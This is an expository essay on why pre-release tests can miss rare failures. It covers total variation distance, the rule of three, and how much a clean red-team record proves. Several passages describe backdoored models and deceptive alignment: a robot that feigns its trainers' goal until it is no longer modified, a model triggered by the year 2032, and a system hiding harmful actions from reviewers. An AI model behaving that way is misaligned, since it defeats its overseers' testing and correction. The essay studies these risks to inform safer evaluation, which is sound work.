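# Policies that agree on almost every test input but diverge on rare ones

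## How can two policies agree on nearly every test input and still differ sharply?

In machine learning, a policy is a rule that gives, for each input, a probability for every possible output. The term comes from reinforcement learning, where the input is an agent's situation and the output is its next action. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) formally describes a language model as a policy. The model receives a prompt, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), draws one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

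Any pre-release test covers a tiny share of the inputs that users could send. Two policies can therefore get almost identical test results and still act in opposite ways on an input that the test rarely or never contains. Fairly elementary probability is enough to work out the size of this gap.

Suppose language model A answers every request acceptably. Model B gives the same answers with the same probabilities, unless the prompt contains one particular phrase, in which case B always does something harmful that A never does. A tester draws prompts at random from what is called the evaluation distribution, and each draw has a one in ten million chance of containing the phrase. The set of inputs on which the two models behave differently is their disagreement region, which here is all prompts that contain the phrase. The region's test mass, written ε, is the probability that a single draw lands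 in it, so ε = 0.0000001.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) defines a formal game about such pairs. An attacker picks a distribution over inputs and a function f that answers 0 or 1. One input is then drawn at random from that distribution to be the trigger, the input that switches the behavior. The attacker must now supply a second function that differs from f on the trigger and on at most a share ε of inputs overall. A defender receives either f with an ordinary random input or the altered function with its trigger, and has to tell which. The Alignment Research Center's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* motivates the work by comparing the altered function to an AI system that behaves well in training to get the chance to behave uncooperatively later. The analogy is loose, since no attacker needs to have planted anything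 in such a system, but the mathematics of the set of inputs where the two functions disagree is the same in both cases.

### Total variation distance

To compare A and B one needs a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. It runs from 0, when the distributions are identical, to 1, when they have no outcome in common. For distributions P and Q over a list of possible outcomes o, it is also half the sum of the differences outcome by outcome:

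TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₒ |P(o) − Q(o)|

The half is there because whatever probability P has in excess on some outcomes it must lack on others, and the sum counts both.

Total variation depends on how much probability moves, regardless of the ratio between the old and new values. Qi and colleagues compare two changes to a model's next-token probabilities. One raises a rare token from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000, a hundredfold increase that shifts less than 0.001 of probability. The other lowers a dominant token from 0.99 to 0.80, which is a mild change as a ratio but shifts 0.19 of probability, making it far larger by total variation.

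*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) uses two equivalent descriptions of total variation distance, TV(P, Q). In the first, a fair coin decides whether an observer sees a draw from P or from Q, and the observer guesses which. The best possible guess is right with probability ½ + ½ TV(P, Q), so the observer does no better than chance at a distance of 0 and is always right at a distance of 1. In the second, a draw from P and a draw from Q are generated together so that they match as often as the two distributions allow. The two draws then differ with probability exactly TV(P, Q). For A and B, this can be done by giving both models the same prompt and the same random numbers, so that their outputs differ only when the phrase comes up.

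### Why the record shows only an average

One entry in a test record is a pair, an input and the output that followed. Write p(x) for the probability that the tester draws input x, and A(o|x) for the probability that model A then gives output o. The pair has probability p(x)A(o|x) if A is under test and p(x)B(o|x) if B is. Putting these into the formula gives

TV(entry from A, entry from B)
= ½ Σₓ Σₒ |p(x)A(o|x) − p(x)B(o|x)|
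= Σₓ p(x) · ½ Σₒ |A(o|x) − B(o|x)|

In the last line, the inner part is the distance between the two models' outputs on a single input x, and the outer sum averages this distance over the evaluation distribution. The distance between two single-entry records therefore equals the average distance between the models' outputs across inputs. The derivation works only because both models receive inputs from the same distribution, which makes p(x) a common factor. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More*, Su, Xiang and colleagues (2026) prove this form of the identity for deployed AI systems. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (2026) derives a version for continuous outputs and applies it to the difference between responses an auditor supplies for scoring and responses the model itself writes to the same prompts.

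The average distance is at most ε because the two output distributions are identical outside the disagreement region, and the inputs inside it have total weight ε and a distance of at most 1 each. For A and B the average is exactly one in ten million, because their outputs on the phrase have nothing in common. If they differed only partly on the phrase, say by a distance of 0.3, the average would be 0.3ε. Total variation measures how much the outputs differ, not how much harm the difference does, so the average for A and B would be the same whether B responded to the phrase with a rude word or with instructions for a weapon.

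A small average distance is still useful to the tester. For any score between 0 and 1 that depends on the input and the output, the average scores of A and B on the evaluation distribution differ by at most ε. If A's accuracy on a benchmark is 91%, B's would be within a hundred-thousandth of a percentage point of that, given enough samples to measure either. This bound applies only to averages over the evaluation distribution.

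Recording each input with its output also matters. Suppose one model answers yes to every question in one half of a test and no to every question in the other half, while a second model does the reverse. If the halves are equally likely, the distance between the two models' distributions of answers is 0, but the distance between their distributions of input-output pairs is 1 because they disagree on every question.

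### Average-case and worst-case agreement

The natural alternative to the average is the maximum, the largest distance between the two models' outputs on any single input. For A and B, the maximum is 1 and the average is 0.0000001. As the phrase becomes rarer, the average approaches 0 but the maximum stays at 1.

*Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that no formula can turn a bound on the average difference between two policies into a bound on the maximum difference for all pairs of policies. The proof uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions, but the same construction works here. Suppose two policies differ by 1 in a single context that occurs with probability p, and by 0 everywhere else. The average difference is then p, which can be arbitrarily small, while the maximum is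 still 1.

Ordinary engineering can produce such a pair without an attacker or a hidden motive, as Li and colleagues describe. Developers often run one copy of a model in fast software that generates text and another copy, with identical parameters, in the software that trains it. The two programs round numbers slightly differently, which usually changes almost nothing. But in a mixture-of-experts model, each token passes through a few subnetworks that the model selects by score, and a tiny rounding difference can change the selection. A token with probability 0.9 in one copy can then have a probability of about 0.001 in the other, a distance of roughly 0.9 between the two copies at that point in the text.

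Whether to use the maximum or the average distance depends on the purpose. Qi and colleagues use each to prove a bound on how far the true gain from a training update can fall short of its estimated gain. For long responses, they find the bound based on the average tighter. That makes sense because their target, the expected reward, is itself an average. The average is not enough for someone who wants to rule out even a single catastrophic response, because that goal concerns the worst case.

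Training, like testing, gives little weight to rare inputs. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, observes that current methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback are good at improving average-case performance but give no good worst-case guarantees. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) attributes this weakness to the training objective, which minimizes expected loss and so leaves a model open to very bad outputs on a small set of rare inputs. If the loss on any input lies between 0 and 1, failing completely on the phrase instead of answering perfectly raises model B's average loss by one ten-millionth, so minimizing average loss puts almost no pressure on the model to correct the failure. A low average loss is therefore compatible with such failures, though this does not show that trained models have them.

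### One hundred thousand tests

A single test entry is a meager record, so suppose the tester draws 100,000 prompts independently. Each draw misses the phrase with probability 1 − ε, and all n draws miss it with probability (1 − ε)^n. The chance of meeting the phrase at least once is

1 − (1 − ε)^n = 1 − (0.9999999)^100,000 ≈ 0.00995

or just under 1%. In the other 99% of cases the tester running B sees nothing that A would not have produced.

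The total variation distance between the two complete records is also 0.00995. Srivastava proves the upper bound in general. The proof matches the draws from the two policies entry by entry, so that each pair of entries differs with probability at most ε. The complete records then differ with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)^n, and the distance cannot exceed that. The distance cannot be smaller here either, because the probability that the record contains at least one instance of the harmful behavior is 0 under A and 1 − (1 − ε)^n under B. The two bounds match exactly because A never produces the harmful behavior, so a single instance proves that the record came from B. If A occasionally did the same thing on the same phrase, a harmful answer would only be evidence for B, and the distance would be smaller.

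If the two models are equally likely beforehand, an observer who has all 100,000 entries can name the right one at most 50.5% of the time. Cleverer scoring cannot raise this figure. Su and colleagues bound the advantage that any test can gain from n samples by nε, here 1%, and the bound covers both keyword rules and language-model judges because they all work from the same input-output pairs. A better judge can catch a subtle failure that a weaker one would overlook, but only if the record contains such a failure.

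Running more tests raises the chance of encountering the phrase, but slowly. The probability that at least one test includes it is 9.5% for a million tests, 63% for ten million and 95% for thirty million. On average, it takes 1/ε tests, or ten million, to encounter the phrase for the first time. These figures assume that ε is known. A tester who has only a record of tests without failures must instead use that record to calculate an upper bound on the unknown failure rate.

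These estimates also assume that the test inputs are independent. Suppose the tester instead writes 1,000 templates, fills in each one a hundred ways, and the phrase is part of a template's fixed wording. The expected number of encounters is still 0.01, but they now come in batches of a hundred, so the chance of at least one falls from about 1% to about 0.01%. The number of test items can therefore greatly overstate how much has been tested.

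### Rare inputs, rare outputs and inputs that never come up

"This failure is rare" can describe quite different situations. Suppose model C has no special phrase. On every prompt, it does the harmful thing with probability one in ten million and otherwise answers as A does. The table compares C with B, and with B under a test whose prompts never contain the phrase.

| Situation | Output distance from A, input by input | Maximum | Average over the test | Chance of seeing a failure in 100,000 tests |
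|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certain failure on rare inputs (B) | 1 on the phrase, 0 elsewhere | 1 | 0.0000001 | about 1% |
| Slight chance of failure on every input (C) | 0.0000001 everywhere | 0.0000001 | 0.0000001 | about 1% |
| Certain failure on inputs the test never draws (B again) | 1 on the phrase, 0 on everything drawn | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If the test can draw the phrase, B and C are equally likely to produce a clean record of any given length. They differ in elicitation probability, the chance that one given query, sampled once, produces the unwanted behavior. For B it is 1 on the phrase and 0 elsewhere, so a tester who suspects the right phrase can trigger the behavior with one query. For C it is one in ten million on every prompt, so sending the same prompt repeatedly works as well as varying it. A model can also combine the two patterns. One that fails one time in 1,000 on one prompt in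 10,000 has the same overall failure rate as B and C.

The consequences after release differ too. A billion queries to C would produce about a hundred failures, spread at random over its users. B would fail only for users who send the phrase, so its total depends entirely on how often they send it, which can be much more or much less often than the tester did. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* is about harmful outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, a range where plain sampling requires too much computation. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for failures that arise from the randomness of generation. It still samples from the original model but shifts effort toward partial responses that seem more likely to end badly. This kind of method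 suits a model like C, but it would find nothing if applied to B on prompts without the phrase, because B cannot produce the behavior from them.

Su and colleagues prove that if the test gives the phrase probability zero, no test of inputs and outputs can do better than chance at any sample size. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026) contains an example that can be checked by hand, in which a controller has to keep a number x from reaching 1 or −1. At each step x becomes 1.1x plus whatever the controller adds, so without correction it moves 10% further from zero. The good controller always adds −0.6x, which halves x at each step. The bad one does the same while x is strictly between −0.5 and 0.5, and adds nothing outside that range.

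If every test starts inside the narrow range, x shrinks toward 0 under both controllers and stays inside the range. The actions, states and outcomes are all identical, so no statistic computed from these tests can distinguish the controllers, however many tests are run. If x starts at 0.5, however, it grows under the bad controller until it passes 1 on the eighth step. When starting points are spread evenly between −0.95 and 0.95, the good controller succeeds from all of them and the bad one from about 53%.

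Inputs with probability zero are routine in testing with a fixed list of prompts. If the list is the whole evaluation distribution, every prompt missing from it has probability zero, and repeated runs only establish behavior on the list. If the list is a random sample from some wider distribution, the calculations with ε apply to that wider distribution. The same 1,000 prompts therefore support different conclusions depending on how the tester chose them. Even a positive probability can be too small to help. Srivastava constructs triggers that a random test prompt matches with probability 2^−k, where k is the length in bits of a secret string. At 128 bits that is about 3 in 10^39, which no practical amount of random testing can distinguish from zero.

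Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, states the zero-probability case for language models in general. The theorem assumes that evaluators observe a finite set of interaction histories, that policies can respond to cues correlated with being under test, and that two policies coincide on the observed histories but diverge elsewhere. No behavioral test confined to those histories can then distinguish the two policies. This conclusion follows almost directly from the last assumption, so how often training produces such pairs remains an empirical question. Santos-Grueiro still considers testing useful because, within the situations it covers, it can expose concrete failures and bound how often they occur.

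### How small differences add up over a long task

The discussion so far has treated an output as one event, but an AI agent that books travel or repairs software takes hundreds or thousands of steps, and each step becomes part of the input to the next. Li and colleagues show that each step increases the distance between two policies' histories by at most the average distance between their next actions, where the average is over the histories that one of the policies produces. Intuitively, if two histories differ after a step, either they already differed or the latest step made them differ. The distance between complete histories is therefore at most the sum of these per-step averages.

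If each step of a 1,000-step task has an independent one-in-ten-million chance of including the phrase, the chance that the phrase appears somewhere in the task is about one in 10,000. A test of 100,000 such tasks contains a hundred million steps, so the phrase would appear at least once with probability above 99.99%. Long tasks therefore expose a rare divergence sooner, in both testing and use, provided the steps vary. A thousand steps spent on near-identical files are equivalent to far fewer independent steps.

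Replacing the per-step averages with the maximum quickly makes the bound useless. In a numerical illustration, Li and colleagues take responses of 4,096 tokens with a largest per-token distance of 0.005. Multiplying the two gives a bound of about 20, which is uninformative because total variation distance never exceeds 1. They set the actual distance between whole responses at 0.05, which is possible when the two policies differ only at a few tokens or in contexts that rarely arise.

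The harm from a divergence can grow faster than its probability. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) recounts a result that Ross and Bagnell published in 2010 about policies trained to copy an expert. If the copy picks a wrong action with probability e at each step, then over H steps it loses at most about eH² in performance, and never more than H. The first mistake can happen at any of the H steps, and the copy may not recover from it, losing up to H further steps of performance. With e at one in ten million and H at 1,000, the expected loss can reach 0.1 of a step per task. It would be 0.0001 if each mistake affected only the step on which it happened. The 2020 paper proves that without further assumptions no learning algorithm can avoid the H² growth in the worst case, even in an interactive setting. The loss can be much smaller in tasks that allow recovery from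 errors.

Total variation distance is uninformative for robots and other systems with continuous actions. Two controllers that steer by 10.00 and 10.01 degrees never choose the same action, so their distance is 1, the maximum, although they may drive alike. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) therefore measures how far apart the actions are. It finds simple-looking settings where a copy's error when it runs on its own exceeds its error on the expert's trajectories by a factor that grows exponentially with task length. The copy can stay close to the expert's actions at every point the expert visited and still end up far from the expert's path.

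## When does a disagreement on rare inputs matter?

For many everyday uses, a disagreement as rare as the one between models A and B hardly matters. Suppose each response causes a loss between 0 and some maximum M, and the loss depends only on the input and the output. The bound on average test scores then carries over to losses, multiplied by M, because at worst all the probability that separates the two models' outputs moves from harmless outputs to ones that cost M:

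|expected loss of A − expected loss of B| ≤ M × (average total variation distance) ≤ Mε

For real use, the deployment mass δ, the probability that one input met in deployment falls in the disagreement region, replaces ε.

Suppose the worst an online shop's assistant can do is issue a wrong $10 refund. If δ is one in ten million, switching from A to B has an expected cost of at most $1,000 over a billion queries. If the queries are independent, the number that go wrong will usually be between 80 and 120, so the shop can budget for the cost and has no reason to care which model it runs. But this calculation depends on the number of queries, on the $10 limit, and on customers sending the phrase no more often than the testers did.

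### The number of uses and the size of a loss

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that evaluation sets typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. Failures that never came up in testing can therefore appear in use even if both kinds of query come from the same distribution. If query i has elicitation probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one failure in N queries is

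1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − p_N)

If queries are drawn at random, the probability that B fails at least once in N queries is 1 − (1 − δ)^N, which passes 50% at about seven million queries. OpenAI has more than a billion active users, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). If each of them sent B one query a day, B would fail about 100 times a day, although a test of 100,000 prompts would have a 99% chance of finding no failures.

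The table combines the number of uses with the size of the loss, again with δ at one in ten million.

| Uses | Expected failures | Chance of at least one | Expected total loss at $10 per failure | Expected total loss at $10 million per failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 cent | $10,000 |
| 10 million | 1 | 63% | $10 | $10 million |
| 1 billion | 100 | over 99.99% | $1,000 | $1 billion |

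An expected loss of $10,000 in the first row means a 99.9% chance of losing nothing and a 0.1% chance of losing $10 million. An insurer with thousands of such clients can work with the average, but a small firm that $10 million would bankrupt cannot, because it would not survive to benefit from the good outcomes. If nobody can repair the loss, the chance of at least one failure matters more than the expected total.

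The same dependence on M appears in the theory of online learning, which studies systems that learn while making a series of decisions. Its usual guarantees bound regret, which is how much worse a learner does than some standard of comparison. *Online Learning 3: Adversarial bandit learning with catastrophes* notes that this regret is often proportional to the gap between the best and worst achievable results. Such bounds guarantee little when the worst result is extremely bad.

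### Low stakes: why average behavior can be enough

Paul Christiano (2021), in *Low-stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. What counts is then the system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Christiano argues that in such a situation developers do not have to anticipate rare inputs before release. The argument has four premises:

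1. No single decision can do much damage. Let ρ be the largest difference in expected value that the choice of one output can make, assuming the system behaves as intended from the next step on.
2. Retraining is quick. Before the decision at step t + k, the model has trained on everything up to step t.
3. The training objective scores decisions correctly.
4. Training on the stream of real inputs works about as well as theory guarantees for convex problems, a well-behaved class in which small downhill steps lead to the best solution.

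Online learning theory bounds the system's total loss over T decisions, compared with a system that always acts as intended, by a constant times ρk√T. If T grows a hundredfold, this bound grows only tenfold, so the bound on the average loss per decision falls by a factor of ten. When inputs change, the model may do badly for a while, but the developers retrain it on the new inputs and the total loss while it adapts stays small.

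The last two premises are the weakest. Christiano concedes that training a neural network is not a convex problem, so the bound is a heuristic expectation in that case. He also concedes that nobody can compute the true value of each decision. Low stakes also do not guarantee safety. If people cannot understand what an AI system is doing, thousands of small decisions can make the situation worse even though each one looks acceptable. The average is still the right thing to measure in that case, but the developers are measuring it wrongly.

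The first two premises depend on timing as well as frequency. A hundred failures spread over a year leave time to retrain after the first few. If the phrase appears in a popular news story and a hundred users paste it within an hour, all the damage happens before anyone can respond. The bound is only meaningful if ρk, which is roughly the damage that can occur before retraining, is small compared with everything at stake.

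Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, apply the idea to an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in an offline data center for a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, and sends back a paper. The company then resets the data center. Training continues throughout, and AI systems debate whether each action was right. Since training will not remove every error, Buhl and colleagues add a term to Christiano's bound, ρε′T, where ρ is the harm from a worst-case error, ε′ is the error rate that remains and T is the number of actions. If ε′ is one in ten million and the agent takes a billion actions, the extra term is 100ρ.

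Whether rare errors matter also depends on how many bad actions the agent would need to sabotage the research. Suppose it takes 1,000 actions per run, errs on one in 1,000, and needs ten errors to succeed. If errors are independent, the chance of ten or more in a run is about one in ten million. If a single error were enough, the chance would be 63%. Ten errors in a run can be much more likely if errors cluster. An agent that behaves perfectly in 999 runs out of 1,000 and errs on every action in the other one has the same average error rate, but its chance of reaching ten errors in a run is one in 1,000. A rare trigger that stays in the agent's context for a whole run could produce this pattern.

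### High stakes: why one failure can be too many

Christiano's *Learning with catastrophes* (2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are not willing to let it happen even once. Its example is a self-driving car that accelerates to 65 mph in a residential area and hits a pedestrian. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* classes destroying all life on Earth as catastrophic, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as merely undesirable. Which failures count as catastrophic depends on what losses people will accept in exchange for the benefits, and this cannot be determined mathematically.

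Christiano's 2016 post assumes that during training a judge can recognize a catastrophic record of observations and actions, including records the trainers made up. In real use there is no time to consult the judge, and a single catastrophe counts as failure however well the system does otherwise. The post also assumes that some policies never cause a catastrophe, whatever the environment does. Under these assumptions, trainers could in principle search every possible environment before each real use, penalize any catastrophe they find, and repeat until none remains. Christiano argues that this process would end if the learner is competent, but the search takes exponential time. A practical version replaces the search with an adversary, a second system trained to find inputs that cause catastrophes. Christiano thinks this approach has serious problems and cannot work on its own.

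In this scheme, the trainers look for catastrophic inputs among all the plausible ones, without weighting them by frequency, so a small ε does not make model B acceptable. The relevant distance between two policies is their largest difference on any plausible input.

A commenter on the post objected that the assumption about safe policies is strong. If the environment can do anything computable and the judge looks only at outcomes, some environment will produce a catastrophic outcome whatever the agent does. So either the environment must be limited or the judge must consider whether the agent decided badly. The post is closer to the second option, since it counts a record as catastrophic only if the agent made a catastrophically bad decision on observations it could reasonably be expected to handle.

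Standard online learning aims for an average regret per step that approaches zero, which implicitly assumes that every mistake is recoverable. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) instead multiply together the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step, which gives the chance of getting through all of them. A system that faces 100 steps with a 10% risk of catastrophe at each survives with a probability of about one in 38,000. A system that faces 10,000 steps with a 1% risk at each has an average risk ten times lower, but its probability of surviving is far below one in a trillion. For the total risk to approach zero, the risk per step has to fall faster than the number of steps grows.

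Plaut and colleagues prove that a learner that consults a supervisor ever more rarely is, in general, nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the supervisor is perfectly safe. But the rate of questions and the total extra risk compared with the supervisor can both approach zero if the supervisor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, and if what the supervisor does on one input is nearly as safe on similar inputs, for some measure of similarity. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) replaces the product with a sum, which represents the total irreversible damage instead of the chance of a single catastrophe.

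Developers can partly control whether the stakes are low or high through how they design the deployment. The agent in the offline data center is low-stakes because it can affect the outside world only through what leaves the data center. Buhl and colleagues say their argument fails if the same model is used where one bad action could do unacceptable harm, because a low error rate no longer prevents disaster and retraining comes too late.

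### When someone selects the rare inputs

So far, δ has been equal to ε. Ordinary changes in what users ask can make them differ, which Wu and Hilton (2024) cite in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* as a reason to care about worst-case performance. The difference can be much larger when people deliberately choose inputs that trigger the failure. Suppose one query in a million comes from somebody who knows B's phrase and uses it on purpose. A billion queries then include 1,000 deliberate failures on top of the 100 accidental ones, so δ is eleven times ε.

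Attackers who do not know the phrase would need ten million attempts on average to find it if they drew prompts at random, as the testers did. They may need far fewer if near misses give them hints or if they can share what they find. According to Alignment Research Center, training against known attacks can fail because, among other reasons, users may search for catastrophic inputs with more resources than the developers had. It also notes that people often get around the safeguards of AI systems shortly after release.

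Selection can also work on outputs. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* describes ten smart people checking actions proposed by an AI system that works against them. The system will probably find something harmful that they miss. Even if only a tiny share of all harmful actions would get past the reviewers, that does not protect them if the system is looking for exactly those actions.

The most speculative possibility is that a model itself waits for rare inputs to pursue its own goal. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) illustrates this with a robot on a small grid. Its trainers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B. It runs five times, and the trainers can modify it only after each of the first two runs. If it goes to B on the first run, they change its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to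 A on the first two runs, they leave its goal unchanged, and it can go to B on the other three. A robot that knew all this and cared about all five runs would therefore achieve its own goal more often by going to A during training.

The argument requires a model that has a goal extending beyond the current run, understands something of what training rewards, and expects the threat of modification to end. Such a model would have reason to look for opportunities that are very good if training is over but too rare to be likely during it. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025) gives the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Testers who never use that date would give the input no weight, but δ could be close to 1 once the year arrives.

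The model might not even need a recognizable signal. The Alignment Research Center observes that a system usually spends more time in use than in training, so a constant, very low chance of misbehaving could go unnoticed in training and still eventually lead to a catastrophe. If the chance is one in a hundred million per run, a million runs in training would have about a 1% chance of revealing the behavior, while a billion runs in deployment would produce it about ten times.

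Whether a disagreement on rare inputs matters depends largely on the severity of the errors that remain after training, which the error rate doesn't measure. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that human judges mostly miss the less severe errors, in which case only inconsequential ones would remain. But a model that waits for good opportunities to cause harm would fail rarely, and on the inputs where failure does the most damage.

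### When a vanishingly rare failure can be ignored

People accept small risks of terrible outcomes, such as when they drive, and it would be odd to hold AI systems to a standard of zero risk that nothing else meets. Even Christiano's 2016 post measures an algorithm by both its probability of catastrophic failure and the reward it earns otherwise, so a very small risk can be compared with a large benefit.

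If losses are small and recoverable, the shop can ignore even a common failure, as long as the expected total loss, NδM, is small compared with the value of the service and the failures do not all happen at once. If a single loss is very large, the expected number of failures, Nδ, has to be small, so more uses require a lower failure rate. To keep the chance of any catastrophe in a billion uses to about one in 1,000, δ has to be at most one in a trillion, which is 100,000 times lower than B's failure rate.

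Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, write that when people query models billions of times a day, "even rare worst-case behaviors will occur." That is true of B, but not of every rare behavior. At a rate of one in 10^15 and a billion queries a day, the chance of any failure in ten years is about 0.4%. If the failure costs $10 million, the expected loss over the decade is about $36,500, which a service of that size can ignore. A 0.4% chance is far too high if the failure could kill everyone.

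These calculations assume that nobody selects the inputs. Srivastava's trigger with a 128-bit secret string is so unlikely to occur by accident in those ten years that the risk is negligible, however large the loss. But anyone who has the string can set off the trigger with one query.

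## What does a test record without failures establish?

In practice, testers don't know the test mass of a failure. They have a clean record, meaning n tests in which they saw no failure, and want to know how high the failure rate p could still be. Here p is the probability that a test on one prompt from the evaluation distribution ends in failure. It equals ε for model B, and for model C it equals the small chance of failure that the model has on every prompt. As long as each test uses a fresh prompt drawn independently of the others, a clean record bounds p in the same way for both models.

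### The rule of three

A model with failure rate p gets through n independent tests without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n. The higher p is, the less likely a clean record becomes. By convention, testers rule out any p that would give a clean record a probability below 5%, so the highest rate they cannot rule out satisfies

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, so

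p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out for doctors in *If Nothing Goes Wrong, Is Everything All Right?* (1983). *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) urges surgeons to remember it when they read about operations with no complications. A surgeon whose first 50 patients all did well can rule out only complication rates above about 6%.

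The exact 95% upper bound is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), the zero-failure case of the Clopper–Pearson interval, which is the standard exact confidence interval for a proportion. For 520 tests it gives 0.574%, and the rule of three gives 0.577%. The Clopper–Pearson interval also applies to records that contain failures. A single failure in n tests raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. These bounds are one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows only 2.5% for error at the upper end, so with no failures its upper limit is about 3.7/n.

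The 95% describes how the method performs over many uses. If the true failure rate is above 3/n, at most about one tester in twenty would get a clean record. The 95% is not the probability that this particular model's rate is below 3/n, which would also depend on what the tester believed beforehand. Model B's 100,000 clean tests give a bound of 3 in 100,000, which is correct but 300 times B's true rate. Model A, which never fails, would get the same bound from the same number of tests.

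After n tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.6/n at 99% confidence and 6.9/n at 99.9%, so going from 95% to 99.9% confidence takes only 2.3 times as many tests. Lowering the bound by a factor of ten takes ten times as many. A billion high-stakes uses might require a failure rate of one in a trillion, and certifying that rate at 95% confidence would take three trillion tests without a failure.

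Bounds from separate tests also combine poorly because their pessimism compounds, as *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out. Suppose a tester runs 300 tests in each of ten categories of harm and sees no failures. The upper bound on the failure rate is then 1% in each category, and the average of the ten bounds is also 1%. Pooling the 3,000 tests bounds the average failure rate at 0.1%. But pooling does not lower the bound for any single category, because a model that fails 1% of the time in one category and never in the other nine also has an average rate of 0.1%.

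### How far a clean record should shift belief

Someone who has to decide whether to release a model may also want to know how much a clean record should change their mind. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works this out for red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to provoke harmful behavior. Kaur compares two hypotheses. Under one, the model fails at an unacceptable rate p. Under the other, it fails at an acceptable rate rp, where r is usually 0.5, because safety reports most often claim to have halved a failure rate. The likelihood ratio of a clean record is its probability under the unacceptable rate divided by its probability under the acceptable one:

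Λ₀ = [(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^n

After the test, the odds that the model is unacceptable are the earlier odds multiplied by the ratio Λ₀. A ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds to a tenth, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

AdvBench, a widely used collection of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. Suppose a policy completes a test of that size without a failure, and someone had given the unacceptable hypothesis a probability of 50% beforehand. If the unacceptable rate is 1 in 100, Λ₀ is about 0.07, and that probability should fall to about 7%. If the rate is 1 in 1,000, Λ₀ is 0.77, and the probability should fall only to about 44%. At 1 in 100,000, the probability should barely change.

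The reason is visible in an approximation for small p:

ln Λ₀ ≈ −np(1 − r)

The magnitude of the right-hand side is the difference between the numbers of failures expected under the two hypotheses. With 520 prompts and an unacceptable rate of 1 in 1,000, those numbers are 0.52 and 0.26. A clean record is the most likely result under both, so it hardly favors one hypothesis over the other. As p falls with n fixed, the difference shrinks towards 0 and Λ₀ approaches 1.

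Kaur uses the term "evidential ceiling" for the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a given testing budget. With a fixed list of prompts, a clean record is the strongest evidence for safety that the test can produce, and rescoring the same results cannot raise the ceiling. Kaur sets the budget at 100,000 independent prompts. A clean record of that size cannot even halve the odds if the unacceptable rate is below about 1.4 in 100,000. For rarer harms, Kaur advises developers to stop building larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. The budget is an assumption about cost, however, and running ten times as many independent tests would lower the threshold tenfold.

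How small Λ₀ has to be depends on how much worse it would be to release an unsafe model than to delay a safe one. If it would be 100 times worse, and the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe before testing, Kaur's rule is to release only if Λ₀ is at most 0.01. Reaching that threshold takes 915 prompts without a failure if the unacceptable failure rate is 1 in 100, 9,204 if it is 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 if it is 1 in 10,000.

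### One failure against a clean record

If the test instead produces exactly one failure, the likelihood ratio is

Λ₁ = (1/r)[(1 − p)/(1 − rp)]^(n−1)

With 520 prompts and an unacceptable rate p of 1 in 1,000, the failure multiplies the odds that the model is unacceptable by Λ₁ = 1.54, while a clean record would have multiplied them by Λ₀ = 0.77. On a logarithmic scale, where doubling the odds counts as much as halving them, the failure is 1.7 times as strong as evidence as the clean record. When p is 1 in 100,000, it is about 266 times as strong. As p falls, Λ₁ approaches 1/r, which is 2 here, and Λ₀ approaches 1.

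The two are equally strong when

p ≈ ln(1/r) / [2n(1 − r)]

which for 520 prompts and r = 0.5 is about 1 in 750. Below this rate one failure outweighs a clean record. Above it the clean record is the stronger evidence, and at 1 in 100 Kaur finds it 1.4 times as strong.

That last figure is less surprising than it sounds, because at an unacceptable rate of 1 in 100, even a single failure in 520 prompts favors the acceptable model. We would expect about 5.2 failures from the unacceptable model and about 2.6 from the acceptable one, so one failure is fewer than expected from either. It is only slightly weaker evidence for the acceptable model than no failures at all. Kaur notes that this reverses at twice the crossing rate, or about 1 in 375, below which a single failure favors the unacceptable model. Only between 1 in 750 and 1 in 375 is a clean record stronger evidence for the acceptable model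 than one failure is for the unacceptable one.

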